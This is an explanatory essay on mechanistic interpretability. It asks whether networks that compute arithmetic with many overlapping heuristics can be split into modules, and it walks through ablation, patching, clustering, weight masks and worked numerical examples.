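# Can a Neural Network Be Split into Modules if It Computes with Many Overlapping Heuristics?

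## The question and the concepts it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that uses a neural network's weights and internal activations to study how it computes its outputs. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these values for the weights, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights do. Researchers usually divide the network into parts, study the parts more or less one at a time, and then build an account of the whole.

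In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. A mechanism is a part of the network's computation that does one job on the inputs where the network uses it. Without this assumption, they argue, a network would have no distinct parts doing different things on different inputs, and nobody could split it into separable functional units. These units are commonly called modules. A module is roughly a part that researchers can describe, test or remove largely on its own.

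Some tasks seem to fit this picture poorly. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". A heuristic here is a small rule in a network that responds to one input pattern and pushes the output towards answers that fit it. One rule might respond to any subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180, and push towards every number in that range. That rule can't pick out an answer alone, but a large collection of such rules can, because the right answer gets a push from most of the rules that apply and a typical wrong answer from only a few. A collection that works this way is a heuristic ensemble.

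Now suppose a network performs a task using dozens of these small rules, which share neurons and weights with each other and with the rules for other tasks. Is there still anything to separate into modules? To answer that, we need some terms for what happens inside a language model and for the experiments researchers do on it.

### How a transformer adds up an answer

Most language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel, the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back in. Nothing overwrites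 the stream. A later layer can only delete what an earlier one wrote by adding its negative. So at any position in the text, leaving out some small terms:

final stream = token's embedding + sum of all attention head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

Attention heads move information between positions. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head could carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the position where the model has to produce "are" or "is". The heads in one layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream.

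The other kind of layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by this activation and adds the result to the stream. The output of the layer is therefore Σ *aₙvₙ*, where *aₙ* is the activation of neuron *n* and *vₙ* is its output vector. A single neuron could implement a heuristic by using its input weights to detect a pattern and its output vector to push towards the answers that go with that pattern.

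To produce the next token, the model takes the dot product of the final stream with a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's logit, its score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities. A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so each logit splits up as well:

logit of token *t* = Σ (*u*ₜ · *c*ᵢ)

where *u*ₜ is the vector for token *t* and the *c*ᵢ are the things that the heads, the neurons and the embedding put into the stream. If a neuron has an activation of 2, and its output vector has a dot product of 0.3 with the vector for "Paris", then the neuron adds 0.6 to the logit of "Paris". Thirty neurons of that size add 18. Nothing in the architecture requires one part to hold the answer, and an ensemble of weak contributions is about as easy to build as a single strong one.

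The model rescales the stream before it computes the logits, so the split is exact only if one holds the scale fixed for the given input. A more serious complication is that later terms in the sum depend on earlier ones. A neuron in a late layer computes its activation from a stream that already contains the output of the earlier layers, so removing an early part may also change the later terms.

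### Taking parts out and swapping them

Ablation means removing a part's contribution, by setting it to zero or an average value, and seeing what changes. If the model stops getting the answer right, the part mattered for that answer.

Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, say "The capital of Italy is", and stores the activations. Then they run it on "The capital of France is" and replace the activation of one part with the stored one. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", that part carries information about which country the prompt names. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of a set of parts *S* on an input *x* as

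*s*(*S*, *x*) = *M*(model on *x*) − *M*(model on *x*, with *S* replaced)

where *M* is whatever the researcher has chosen to measure, often the logit of the right answer or its lead over a wrong one. The same formula covers ablation, with zero or an average as the replacement. The choice of *M* matters more than it might seem, as the example below shows.

With enough of these interventions one can look for a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a chosen task. The nodes are things like heads and MLP layers, and the edges run from each part to the later parts that take in its output. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how well the remainder performs. Faithfulness is how closely a proposed part or explanation reproduces what the full network does. Nikankin and colleagues compute it for a circuit *c*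 like this:

faithfulness = (score of *c* − score with everything ablated) / (score of full model − score with everything ablated)

If the full model scores 1.0, a model with every part ablated scores 0.2, and the circuit scores 0.9, then faithfulness is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

The replacement value affects how hard this test is to pass. Averages and activations from other prompts still carry information, and a circuit may depend on that information without anyone noticing. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish circuits from sheaves, which still perform the task when everything outside them is set to zero.

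### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection. A common explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French".

A two-dimensional example shows how this works. Three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, taking the dot product with each direction gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, both at strength 1, their readings drop to 0.5 each because they interfere with each other. So the scheme causes little error when few features are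 present at once, but it gets noisier as more of them appear together.

Superposition would help a transformer fit the outputs of many neurons into its residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. However, Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis and note that neurons can respond to several unrelated things for other reasons.

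### Two networks, one part removed

In this example with invented numbers, two networks give the same right answer to the same question. In both, the right answer has a logit of 5.0 and the strongest wrong answer has a logit of 3.0. The wrong answer's logit comes from other parts of the network and does not change.

Network A has a chain of three parts. The first finds the relevant word, the second looks up a fact about it, and the third writes the answer by adding 5.0 to the correct answer's logit. The second and third parts each need the output of the part before.

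Network B has ten parts that each add 0.5. Think of them as ten weak votes. None of them depends on the others.

| Intervention | Logit of right answer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A, nothing ablated | 5.0 | right |
| A, any one part ablated | 0.0 | wrong |
| B, nothing ablated | 5.0 | right |
| B, any one vote ablated | 4.5 | right |
| B, five votes ablated | 2.5 | wrong |
| B, all votes but one ablated | 0.5 | wrong |

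In network A, ablating the parts one at a time shows that all three are indispensable, and a researcher can then study what each one does. In network B, the answer stays correct after each of the ten ablations, so a researcher who checks only correctness might well conclude that none of the ten parts matters, even though together they are the whole mechanism. Measuring the logit helps, because it drops by 0.5 in each test. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as the fraction of performance lost when a part is removed. With the logit as the measure, the score is 1.0 for each part of A and 0.1 for each vote in B.

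Even the logit can mislead, because the parts of a real network respond to each other. Suppose network B also has an eleventh part, which subtracts 0.2 from the right answer whenever the first vote is present. Ablating the first vote also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Researchers call this self-repair, because other parts appear to compensate for the missing one, and the ablation understates what the missing part did. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that nothing is repaired. They say the opposing parts, which they call counterweights, are already active in the intact model, and ablation only removes their opposition. They tested this on two tasks, so the explanation may be incomplete.

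Suppose four of B's ten votes also add 0.5 each to the right answer on a second task, and three other parts do the same, for a total of 3.5 against 2.0 for the strongest wrong answer. Somebody who wants to remove the first task could ablate all ten votes, but the right answer on the second task would then fall to 1.5, and that task would fail too. Ablating only the six votes that the second task doesn't use would lower the right answer on the first task to 2.0, enough to make it fail, and leave the second task unaffected. But four tenths of the original mechanism would remain in the network, and further training could bring the answer back by adding a few new votes.

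### Three different obstacles

Network B is an ensemble, meaning that many mechanisms contribute to one output and none is sufficient alone. This affects the size of the unit needed for an explanation. One can describe each mechanism perfectly well, but that description explains only a tenth of one answer, and explaining the whole answer requires the set of ten. With hundreds of heuristics, it also becomes unclear where the set ends, because some will each contribute almost nothing.

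Redundancy, by contrast, means that several mechanisms could each do the job alone. Suppose a network C has two separate copies of A's chain. If we ablate part of one copy, C still gives the right answer, just as B does when we ablate part of it. But if we keep only one mechanism and ablate the rest, one chain is enough for C to give the right answer, while one vote is far from enough for B. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) makes the related point that ablating single units cannot distinguish many redundant copies of a computation from one computation spread over many units.

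Redundancy means that a network's faithful circuit may not be unique. Two researchers could each find a faithful circuit in network C, with no parts in common, and neither would have made a mistake. Chen and colleagues also distinguish this case, in which both chains run all the time, from backup parts, which stay largely inactive until someone ablates the main ones.

Researchers often confuse these terms. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, measures "redundancy" among attention heads. But it describes their contributions as "individually insufficient but collectively necessary", which is the definition of an ensemble. The confusion is understandable, because an ensemble with more votes than it needs does have some redundancy. In network B, any seven of the ten votes give 3.5, which beats 3.0. There are therefore 120 different minimal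 circuits that get the answer right, and any two of them share at least four votes. A researcher who requires only the right answer could find any of these circuits. If they require the full logit of 5.0, the circuit must include all ten votes, so it is unique again.

Superposition concerns how mechanisms are distributed across neurons, regardless of how many mechanisms there are. When mechanisms share neurons, ablating the neurons of one harms the others. Network A is a simple chain, but it could still be hard to cut out if its three parts were spread over hundreds of neurons that also serve other purposes. An ensemble could be easy to cut if each heuristic had its own neuron.

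The four shared votes in network B could arise in two ways, and ablating them would give the same result in either case. One rule may serve both tasks. For example, "the text is about France" helps to name both a capital and a currency, so there would be nothing to separate. Alternatively, two unrelated rules may use the same neurons. A method that divides the network into something other than groups of neurons might still separate the rules.

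## Structural and functional definitions of a module

A module is a part of a network that works largely on its own, which can mean at least two things. A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to everything else. A functional module is whatever part of the network does one particular job, wherever its neurons are. The two definitions often pick out different parts, so researchers can't skip experiments and find functional modules just by looking at the weights.

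### Strong connections inside, weak ones outside

The structural definition goes back to Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which applied the idea of near-decomposability to physical, biological and social systems. In a nearly decomposable system, the parts affect each other, but only weakly compared with the interactions inside each part. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* summarises Simon's example of heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building. Cubicles with thin partitions soon reach a common temperature, while rooms with thick walls take much longer to even out.

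*Complex systems* (2011) quotes two propositions about such systems. The first is that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and the second is that it depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run. So you can predict a room's temperature over the next few minutes without considering the other rooms, and over the next day all you need to know about them is their average temperatures.

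A transformer runs through its layers once for each token, so it has no short run in which the rest of the network has not yet had time to affect a group. The part of Simon's account that carried over to neural networks was the comparison between connections inside a group and connections that leave it.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made this comparison on trained networks. They turn the network into a graph in which every neuron is a node, and the edge between two neurons in neighbouring layers has the absolute value of their weight. Then they divide the neurons into *k* groups and compute the normalised cut:

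n-cut(*X*₁, …, *X*ₖ) = Σ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

*W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group *X*ᵢ. The volume, vol(*X*ᵢ), adds up the edge weights of every neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once from each end. A low n-cut means that little of the weight crosses between groups. The volume also stops the measure from rewarding trivial splits: a group of one neuron has no internal edges, so it contributes 1, the worst possible value. (The scale varies between papers. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) puts a factor of ½ in front, which halves every value.)

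Take an invented network of six units. Units 1 to 4 are hidden neurons, units 5 and 6 are outputs, and we ignore the inputs. The weights are:

| From | To unit 5 | To unit 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Unit 4 | 1 | 4 |

The obvious split is {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}. Four edges cross it, each with a weight of 1, so *W* is 4 for both groups. The edge weights sum to 5 at unit 1, 5 at unit 2 and 10 at unit 5, so the volume of their group is 20. By symmetry, the other group's volume is also 20. The n-cut is therefore 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. If we split the network into {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6} instead, the edges between the groups have a total weight of 10 and the n-cut rises to 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.0.

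Filan and colleagues also interpret the n-cut as a probability. If we pick one of the *k* groups at random, then pick an edge attached to one of its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge leaves the group is the n-cut divided by *k*. For the better split above, this is 0.4/2, or one in five.

Finding the split with the lowest n-cut is computationally hard, so they approximate it with spectral clustering, usually with 12 groups. Because any uneven set of weights will form some clusters by chance, they compare each network with copies whose weights are randomly shuffled within each layer. Their multi-layer perceptrons for image classification reliably had a lower n-cut than 98% of the shuffled copies, as long as training didn't include a penalty on large weights. Large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had a lower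 n-cut than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies.

The effect is modest, however. In one experiment, Filan and colleagues trained ten perceptrons to recognise handwritten digits, using a regularisation method called dropout, and pruned away most of the weights. When divided into ten groups, every network had a lower n-cut than all 320 of its shuffles. The average n-cut was 6.69, against 7.42 for the shuffles. Dividing by ten gives the share of the weight attached to a typical group that led out of it, which was about 67%, compared with 74% by chance. The clusters are real, but with about two thirds of the weight leading out of a typical group, these networks hardly count as nearly decomposable.

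### One part, one job

The n-cut doesn't measure what a cluster does or which inputs activate its neurons. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) raised this objection to an early version of the clustering work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020). It instead defines a module by function, as the subset of weights responsible for a chosen job. It uses weights because two jobs can use the same neuron but different weights, so jobs that share a neuron may share little computation.

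To find a module, researchers can first train a network on the full task and freeze its weights. They then pick a job, such as addition, and give each weight an initial probability of 0.9 of staying in the network. At each training step, they sample a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities, multiply the weights by it, and adjust the probabilities so that the masked network gets better at the job. A penalty pushes all the probabilities down, so weights that the job doesn't need tend to drop out. The mask must contain only zeros and ones because fractional values would rescale the weights, and training could then build a new function instead of finding an existing one.

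Csordás and colleagues used this tool to test whether a network uses different weights for very different jobs (specialisation) and the same weights whenever it has to do the same job (reuse).

To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which one to perform. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the middle layers than in the input and output layers, which suggests some specialisation. A feedforward network with the addition mask tended to add even when the input specified multiplication. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

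The reuse test gave a clearer result. The network had to compute two separate sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output neurons for each. One adder would be enough for both, but the networks learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights. With the mask for the first sum applied, the feedforward network scored 100% on that sum and 1% on the second, which is chance level with a hundred possible answers. Inverting the mask, which removes exactly the weights it had kept, reduced accuracy on the first sum to 20% but left the second at 94%. In the LSTM, the figures after inversion were 2% and 100%.

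Two additions shared almost no weights, while addition and multiplication shared weights near the inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the computation is the same. They argue that this is because reusing a module requires routing different data into it and back out, which is hard for ordinary networks to learn.

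Another experiment by Csordás and colleagues points to something close to a heuristic ensemble. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice" that the network has to translate into a sequence of moves. They then trained a mask on a subset of the commands that included "jump" alone but not in combination with other words. If the network had a general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept it, because other commands in the subset needed it. But the masked networks did much worse on the combinations left out of the subset, and in the LSTM the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump move. They suggest that the network had learned to detect many separate patterns in which "jump" was the right output, and that the last layer combined them.

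A mask like this shows that some weights are enough for a job, but not that the full network relies on them. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, point out that masks can find high-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights. In their experiments, masks worked substantially better on trained networks, so they partly reflect what the networks learned. Inverting the mask also helps, but only when the jobs use entirely separate weights.

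### When structure and function come apart

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) tested how closely the two definitions agree by fixing a network's structure and measuring the function that developed. The study used small recurrent networks made of two groups of neurons, with every possible connection inside each group and only a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them. In the main experiment, each group had 25 neurons and received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they were both odd, both even, or mixed. In an ideal modular solution, each group recognises its own digit and sends the other group a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

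They measure structure with *Q*, which compares the share of connections inside the groups with the share one would expect if the connections were random. For this design it works out as

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / (2(1 + *p*))

*Q* is 0 when every possible connection between the groups exists (*p* = 1) and about 0.41 when a tenth of them do (*p* = 0.1). It approaches its maximum of 0.5 as *p* approaches 0.

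To measure function, they freeze the trained network and train a separate readout to identify a digit from one group's activity. They rescale the readout's accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. A group's specialisation is its score on the first digit minus its score on the second, and the network's specialisation is half the absolute difference between the two groups' values. If each group scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.7 on the other, the network scores 0.2. Two other measures, one based on ablating a group and one on correlations in its activity, showed a similar pattern.

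Even with *Q* above 0.4, the networks specialised only weakly, and the measures rose sharply only as *Q* neared its maximum. In the 2021 version, which used groups of 100 neurons, two of the three measures began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49, meaning that fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the groups were present. At *Q* = 0.35, Béna and Goodman found little or no specialisation. By the formula, that value corresponds to roughly 1,800 connections in each direction, although one bit of communication would be enough for the task.

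Limiting the size of the groups or the number of connections between them made more difference. Size mattered most when both groups received both digits, and the groups specialised once a single group was too small to recognise both by itself. When each group received only its own digit, the number of connections mattered most. Specialisation also required the digits to vary independently, so that neither was a good guide to the other.

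These are toy networks, and the measures only cover two groups that the experimenters chose in advance. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that the measures would miss a function spread across both groups. They also cite *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* as evidence that functional specialisation can appear without modular structure. That possibility is more relevant to heuristic ensembles, because the members of an ensemble need not be neighbours in the graph.

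A more recent experiment shows that functional measures can also disagree with each other. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) trained image classifiers with an added penalty that concentrates the weights inside four preset groups. Knowing which group responded most strongly gave 0.049 nats of information about an image's class, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network. Both values are close to zero, since the maximum with four groups is about 1.39. Yet ablating a group lowered accuracy by 37 percentage points on the classes that mostly activated it and by only 16 points on the others.

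The penalty had almost no effect on the information measure, but the groups look specialised in the damage test. The damage result needs some caution because ablating a group in the ordinary network also hurt its own classes more than other classes, by 32 points against 22. In the network with the penalty, most classes also belonged to only two or three of the four groups.

The clustering and masking results from 2020 and 2021 are dated, and they come from image classifiers and small networks on artificial tasks. Their definitions are safer to apply to language models than their percentages. Bushnaq and colleagues do study a language model, but they assume it has separable parts and then look for them in its weights.

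### Four tests for a candidate part

Béna and Goodman take some of their criteria from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of modules in the mind. For example, damage to one module should leave the others working, and a module should have limited access to information outside itself. These criteria, together with the experiments on masks and clusters, suggest four tests for any proposed part of a network.

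| Test | Intervention or measurement | The part passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Selective damage | Ablate the part | its job fails and other jobs still work |
| Sufficiency in isolation | Ablate everything else | its job still works |
| Reuse across tasks | Find the part on one task and ablate it on another that needs the same job | the other task fails too |
| Weak interaction with the rest | Measure the connections that leave the part, or how far its effect changes when other parts change | both are small |

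Passing one test doesn't imply passing the others. The adders in the double-addition experiment passed the tests for selective damage and sufficiency but failed the one for reuse. Rossigneux and Haroun found that when all of a network's groups stayed active during training, the groups came to favour particular classes. But the groups didn't work reliably alone, because training had never required them to.

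The six-unit network shows how this happens in an ensemble. If all four hidden units have an activation of 1, each output unit receives a total of 10. Unit 5 answers task 1 and is right if its total is above 8.5. Unit 6 answers task 2 and only needs a total above 7, because the wrong answers are weaker. Each hidden unit is a heuristic that pushes strongly towards one right answer and weakly towards the other, and none is sufficient alone.

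| Hidden units left in place | Task 1 (needs more than 8.5) | Task 2 (needs more than 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 10, right | 10, right |
| 3 and 4 | 2, wrong | 8, right |
| 1 and 2 | 8, wrong | 2, wrong |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 9, right | 6, wrong |
| 4 | 1, wrong | 4, wrong |

Units 1 and 2 look like the module for task 1. They belong to the split with the low n-cut, and they add 8 to unit 5 whether or not units 3 and 4 are present, so they pass the weak interaction test. They also pass the selective damage test, because removing them breaks task 1 and leaves task 2 working. But on their own they reach only 8, which isn't enough for task 1, so they fail the sufficiency test.

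Units 3 and 4 have the same wiring in mirror image, but the result for task 2 is the opposite. They can perform task 2 alone, but removing them breaks both tasks. The difference comes entirely from how strong the wrong answers are, which the n-cut doesn't measure.

Adding unit 3 to units 1 and 2 makes the group sufficient for task 1, but removing all three also breaks task 2. The corresponding split, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4, 6}, has a worse n-cut of about 0.75. No group of hidden units passes both the selective-damage and sufficiency tests on either task. Treating all four hidden units as one population doesn't help, because they serve both tasks.

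Units 3 and 4 pass the reuse test if both tasks need the same rule, but not if unrelated rules share the same neurons. As with the shared votes in network B, we can't tell which is the case from the numbers alone. The sufficiency result also depends on the replacement value. If we set units 3 and 4 to an average activation of 0.5 instead of zero, unit 5 receives 9, and units 1 and 2 now pass sufficiency.

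Dividing the network by weights instead of neurons, as Csordás and colleagues do, separates the two tasks completely, but only at the last step. The four weights into unit 5 are enough for task 1, and removing them doesn't affect task 2. The same holds for unit 6 and task 2. But both tasks still depend on the input weights of the hidden units, which detect the patterns that the heuristics respond to.

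## Arithmetic as a case of many small mechanisms

Arithmetic provides a real heuristic ensemble to try the four tests on. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such an ensemble in four open models released between 2021 and 2024: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They didn't fine-tune any of the models on arithmetic.

Their prompts are short. For example, "226 − 68 =" has four tokens: two numbers, an operator and the equals sign. The answer is always a single token, so the model has to produce "158" at once instead of one digit at a time. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do arithmetic differently if it splits numbers into digits, because the methods people learn at school handle each digit separately.

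They also kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. This excludes few addition and subtraction prompts for Llama3-8B, which gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right. Pythia gets only 30% and 4% right, so its results cover only the minority of these prompts that it can solve. The main results come from Llama3-8B.

### From the whole network to 200 neurons per layer

Nikankin and colleagues first used activation patching to find the important attention heads and MLP layers. When they patched one head or layer in "226 − 68 =" with its output on, say, "21 + 17 =", they measured how far the model moved from 158 towards 38:

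effect = ½ × [(*P\**(38) − *P*(38)) / *P*(38) + (*P*(158) − *P\**(158)) / *P\**(158)]

*P* is a probability before the patch and *P\** is the same probability after it. If a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03 and lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4, the two fractions are 2 and 1, so the effect is 1.5.

The resulting circuit contains most of the MLP layers but few attention heads. The first MLP layer processes each number at its own position, and some of its neurons respond to, for example, numbers above 100 or numbers ending in 8. A few heads copy the operands and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. Nikankin and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's activations. The probes could predict the answer accurately only at the last position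 and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

With everything outside the circuit set to its average activation, faithfulness averaged 0.96. Multiplication needed 20 attention heads to reach 0.90, while six were enough for each of the other operators.

They then patched the neurons in the later MLP layers one at a time and found that very few had a large effect. Keeping the top 200 neurons in each of these layers (about 1.5%) was enough for high faithfulness. Over 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons for each operator.

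The paper states that about 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, but this is hard to reconcile with its appendix, where the neurons shared by two operators make up 54% of all the neurons in either set, on average. For two sets of 3,200, that is roughly 2,240 shared neurons, or 70% of each set, which leaves about 30% unique to each operator. The 45% is probably the share of the combined set that belongs to only one of the two operators.

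### From neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of operands from 0 to 300 to see what it responds to. They also compared its output vector with the vector for each number to see which numbers it makes the model more likely to output. The rule about subtractions with results between 150 and 180 comes from a neuron in layer 24.

That neuron is a direct heuristic, meaning that it responds to a combination of both operands and its output vector pushes towards the answers that fit. An indirect heuristic responds to a single operand, and its output vector often encodes information for later layers instead of an answer. For example, one neuron in layer 16 responds to small operands in addition prompts, but the numbers it pushes towards most strongly include 922, 169 and 322, which have no obvious connection to them.

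After looking at many of these plots, they defined five types of rule. The first three require a number to lie in some range, to leave a certain remainder when divided, or to have certain digits. The fourth requires the two operands to be equal. The fifth, found only in division, pushes towards a small set of unrelated results.

An algorithm then compared each neuron with each rule. For example, with operands from 0 to 300, 4,216 prompts fit the rule for subtraction results between 150 and 180. The algorithm took the 4,216 prompts on which the neuron contributed most to the right answer, and assigned the rule to the neuron if at least 60% of them, or 2,530, fit the rule. For a neuron unrelated to the rule, only about 9% would fit, so the 60% threshold is demanding. It is much easier to reach for a rule like "the first operand is even", because about half of all prompts fit that rule.

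This procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operator, and many got more than one. For example, a neuron in the last layer that pushes the output towards the numbers from 250 to 259 has the labels "result between 240 and 270", "result between 250 and 300" and "tens digit is 5".

The 91% also depends on having a long list of rules to choose from. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried the same kind of matching on 320 important addition neurons in Llama3-8B, using only rules about a single digit of the result. They could label 66 of them, or about 20%, which suggests that many of these neurons don't correspond neatly to one digit of the answer. The lower figure is compatible with the 91% because they left out ranges, remainders and every rule about operands.

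### "226 − 68 =" as a sum of weak votes

The right answer to "226 − 68 =" is 158. Suppose six direct heuristics are active on this prompt, and each adds 0.5 to the logit of every number that fits its rule. Each rule is of a type that Nikankin and colleagues found, but the selection and the strengths are invented.

| Rule | 158 | 152 | 153 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
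| Between 150 and 160 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Last digit is 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **3.0** | **2.0** | **2.0** | **2.0** | **2.0** |

No other number gets more than 2.0, so 158 wins by a full point even though every rule also supports many wrong answers. If we ablate any one of the six rules, 158 still wins with 2.5. If we ablate the last three, which all concern the final digit, the numbers from 150 to 159 tie at 1.5. If we ablate the first three instead, every number ending in 8 ties.

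The direct heuristics also need input, which indirect heuristics in earlier layers could supply. For example, these could indicate that 226 and 68 are both even, which makes the result even. The six votes may therefore depend on some of the same earlier neurons. If they do, ablating one of those neurons could weaken several votes at once.

### Removing one rule, or all the rules for one prompt

In the first of two ablation experiments, Nikankin and colleagues took one heuristic at a time and set all the neurons labeled with it to zero. They tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the heuristic and 100 that didn't. Accuracy dropped by an average of 29 points from 95% on the prompts that fit, and by less on the others, so the labels partly predict which prompts a neuron matters for.

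But with a rule removed, the model still correctly answered about two thirds of the prompts that fit it. Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons: other heuristics still support the answer, as in the table above, and some neurons don't respond to every prompt that fits their label.

The second experiment started from individual prompts instead. For each one, the researchers listed the rules that fit its operands and correct result, then ablated the neurons that best matched those rules. Accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit the prompt. They repeated this at many points in Pythia's training, and each time, ablating 25 of the matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is good evidence for an ensemble, because the rules that fit a prompt matter far more together than individually.

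Their analysis of wrong answers also supports the idea of weak votes. Prompts the model got wrong had slightly more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller. The model can therefore fail on a prompt because the votes are weak, even when there are plenty of them.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

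In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a different method on a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found more structure among the rules. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, made of features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how those features affect each other on a given prompt.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two parallel pathways for computing 36 + 59. One estimates the sum's rough size, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to one for sums ending in 5. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the two pathways together give 95 as long as the rough estimate is within about five.

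The split resembles the two halves of the table for "226 − 68 =", where three rules determine the approximate size and three determine the last digit. A heuristic ensemble can therefore have some internal organisation, with groups of rules that each determine one aspect of the answer. However, the model needs both pathways to produce 95.

The last-digit feature was also active in text without a written-out sum, including tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the last-digit feature with the one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, confirming that the model reuses the feature to predict the year.

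The pathways come from the replacement model, though, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Asking Claude directly doesn't help either, because when asked how it got 95, it describes the school method of carrying the 1, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

### The arithmetic neurons as a whole

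So far, we have considered single rules as candidate modules. If we instead treat all of a model's arithmetic neurons as one candidate, it does much better on the four tests.

Selective damage is easy to show within arithmetic. When Du and colleagues set the 320 neurons they had selected to zero, addition accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.3%. Setting 320 randomly chosen neurons to zero had no effect.

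Whether other abilities survive is less certain. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, by Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), cites earlier work as showing that many of them are comparatively unaffected, but gives no figures. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) provides indirect evidence. It compared the 400 most important neurons in one layer for different tasks. The overlap between arithmetic and factual recall was 9% to 10%, as expected for two random lists. So the important neurons for these two tasks are neither systematically shared nor systematically separate.

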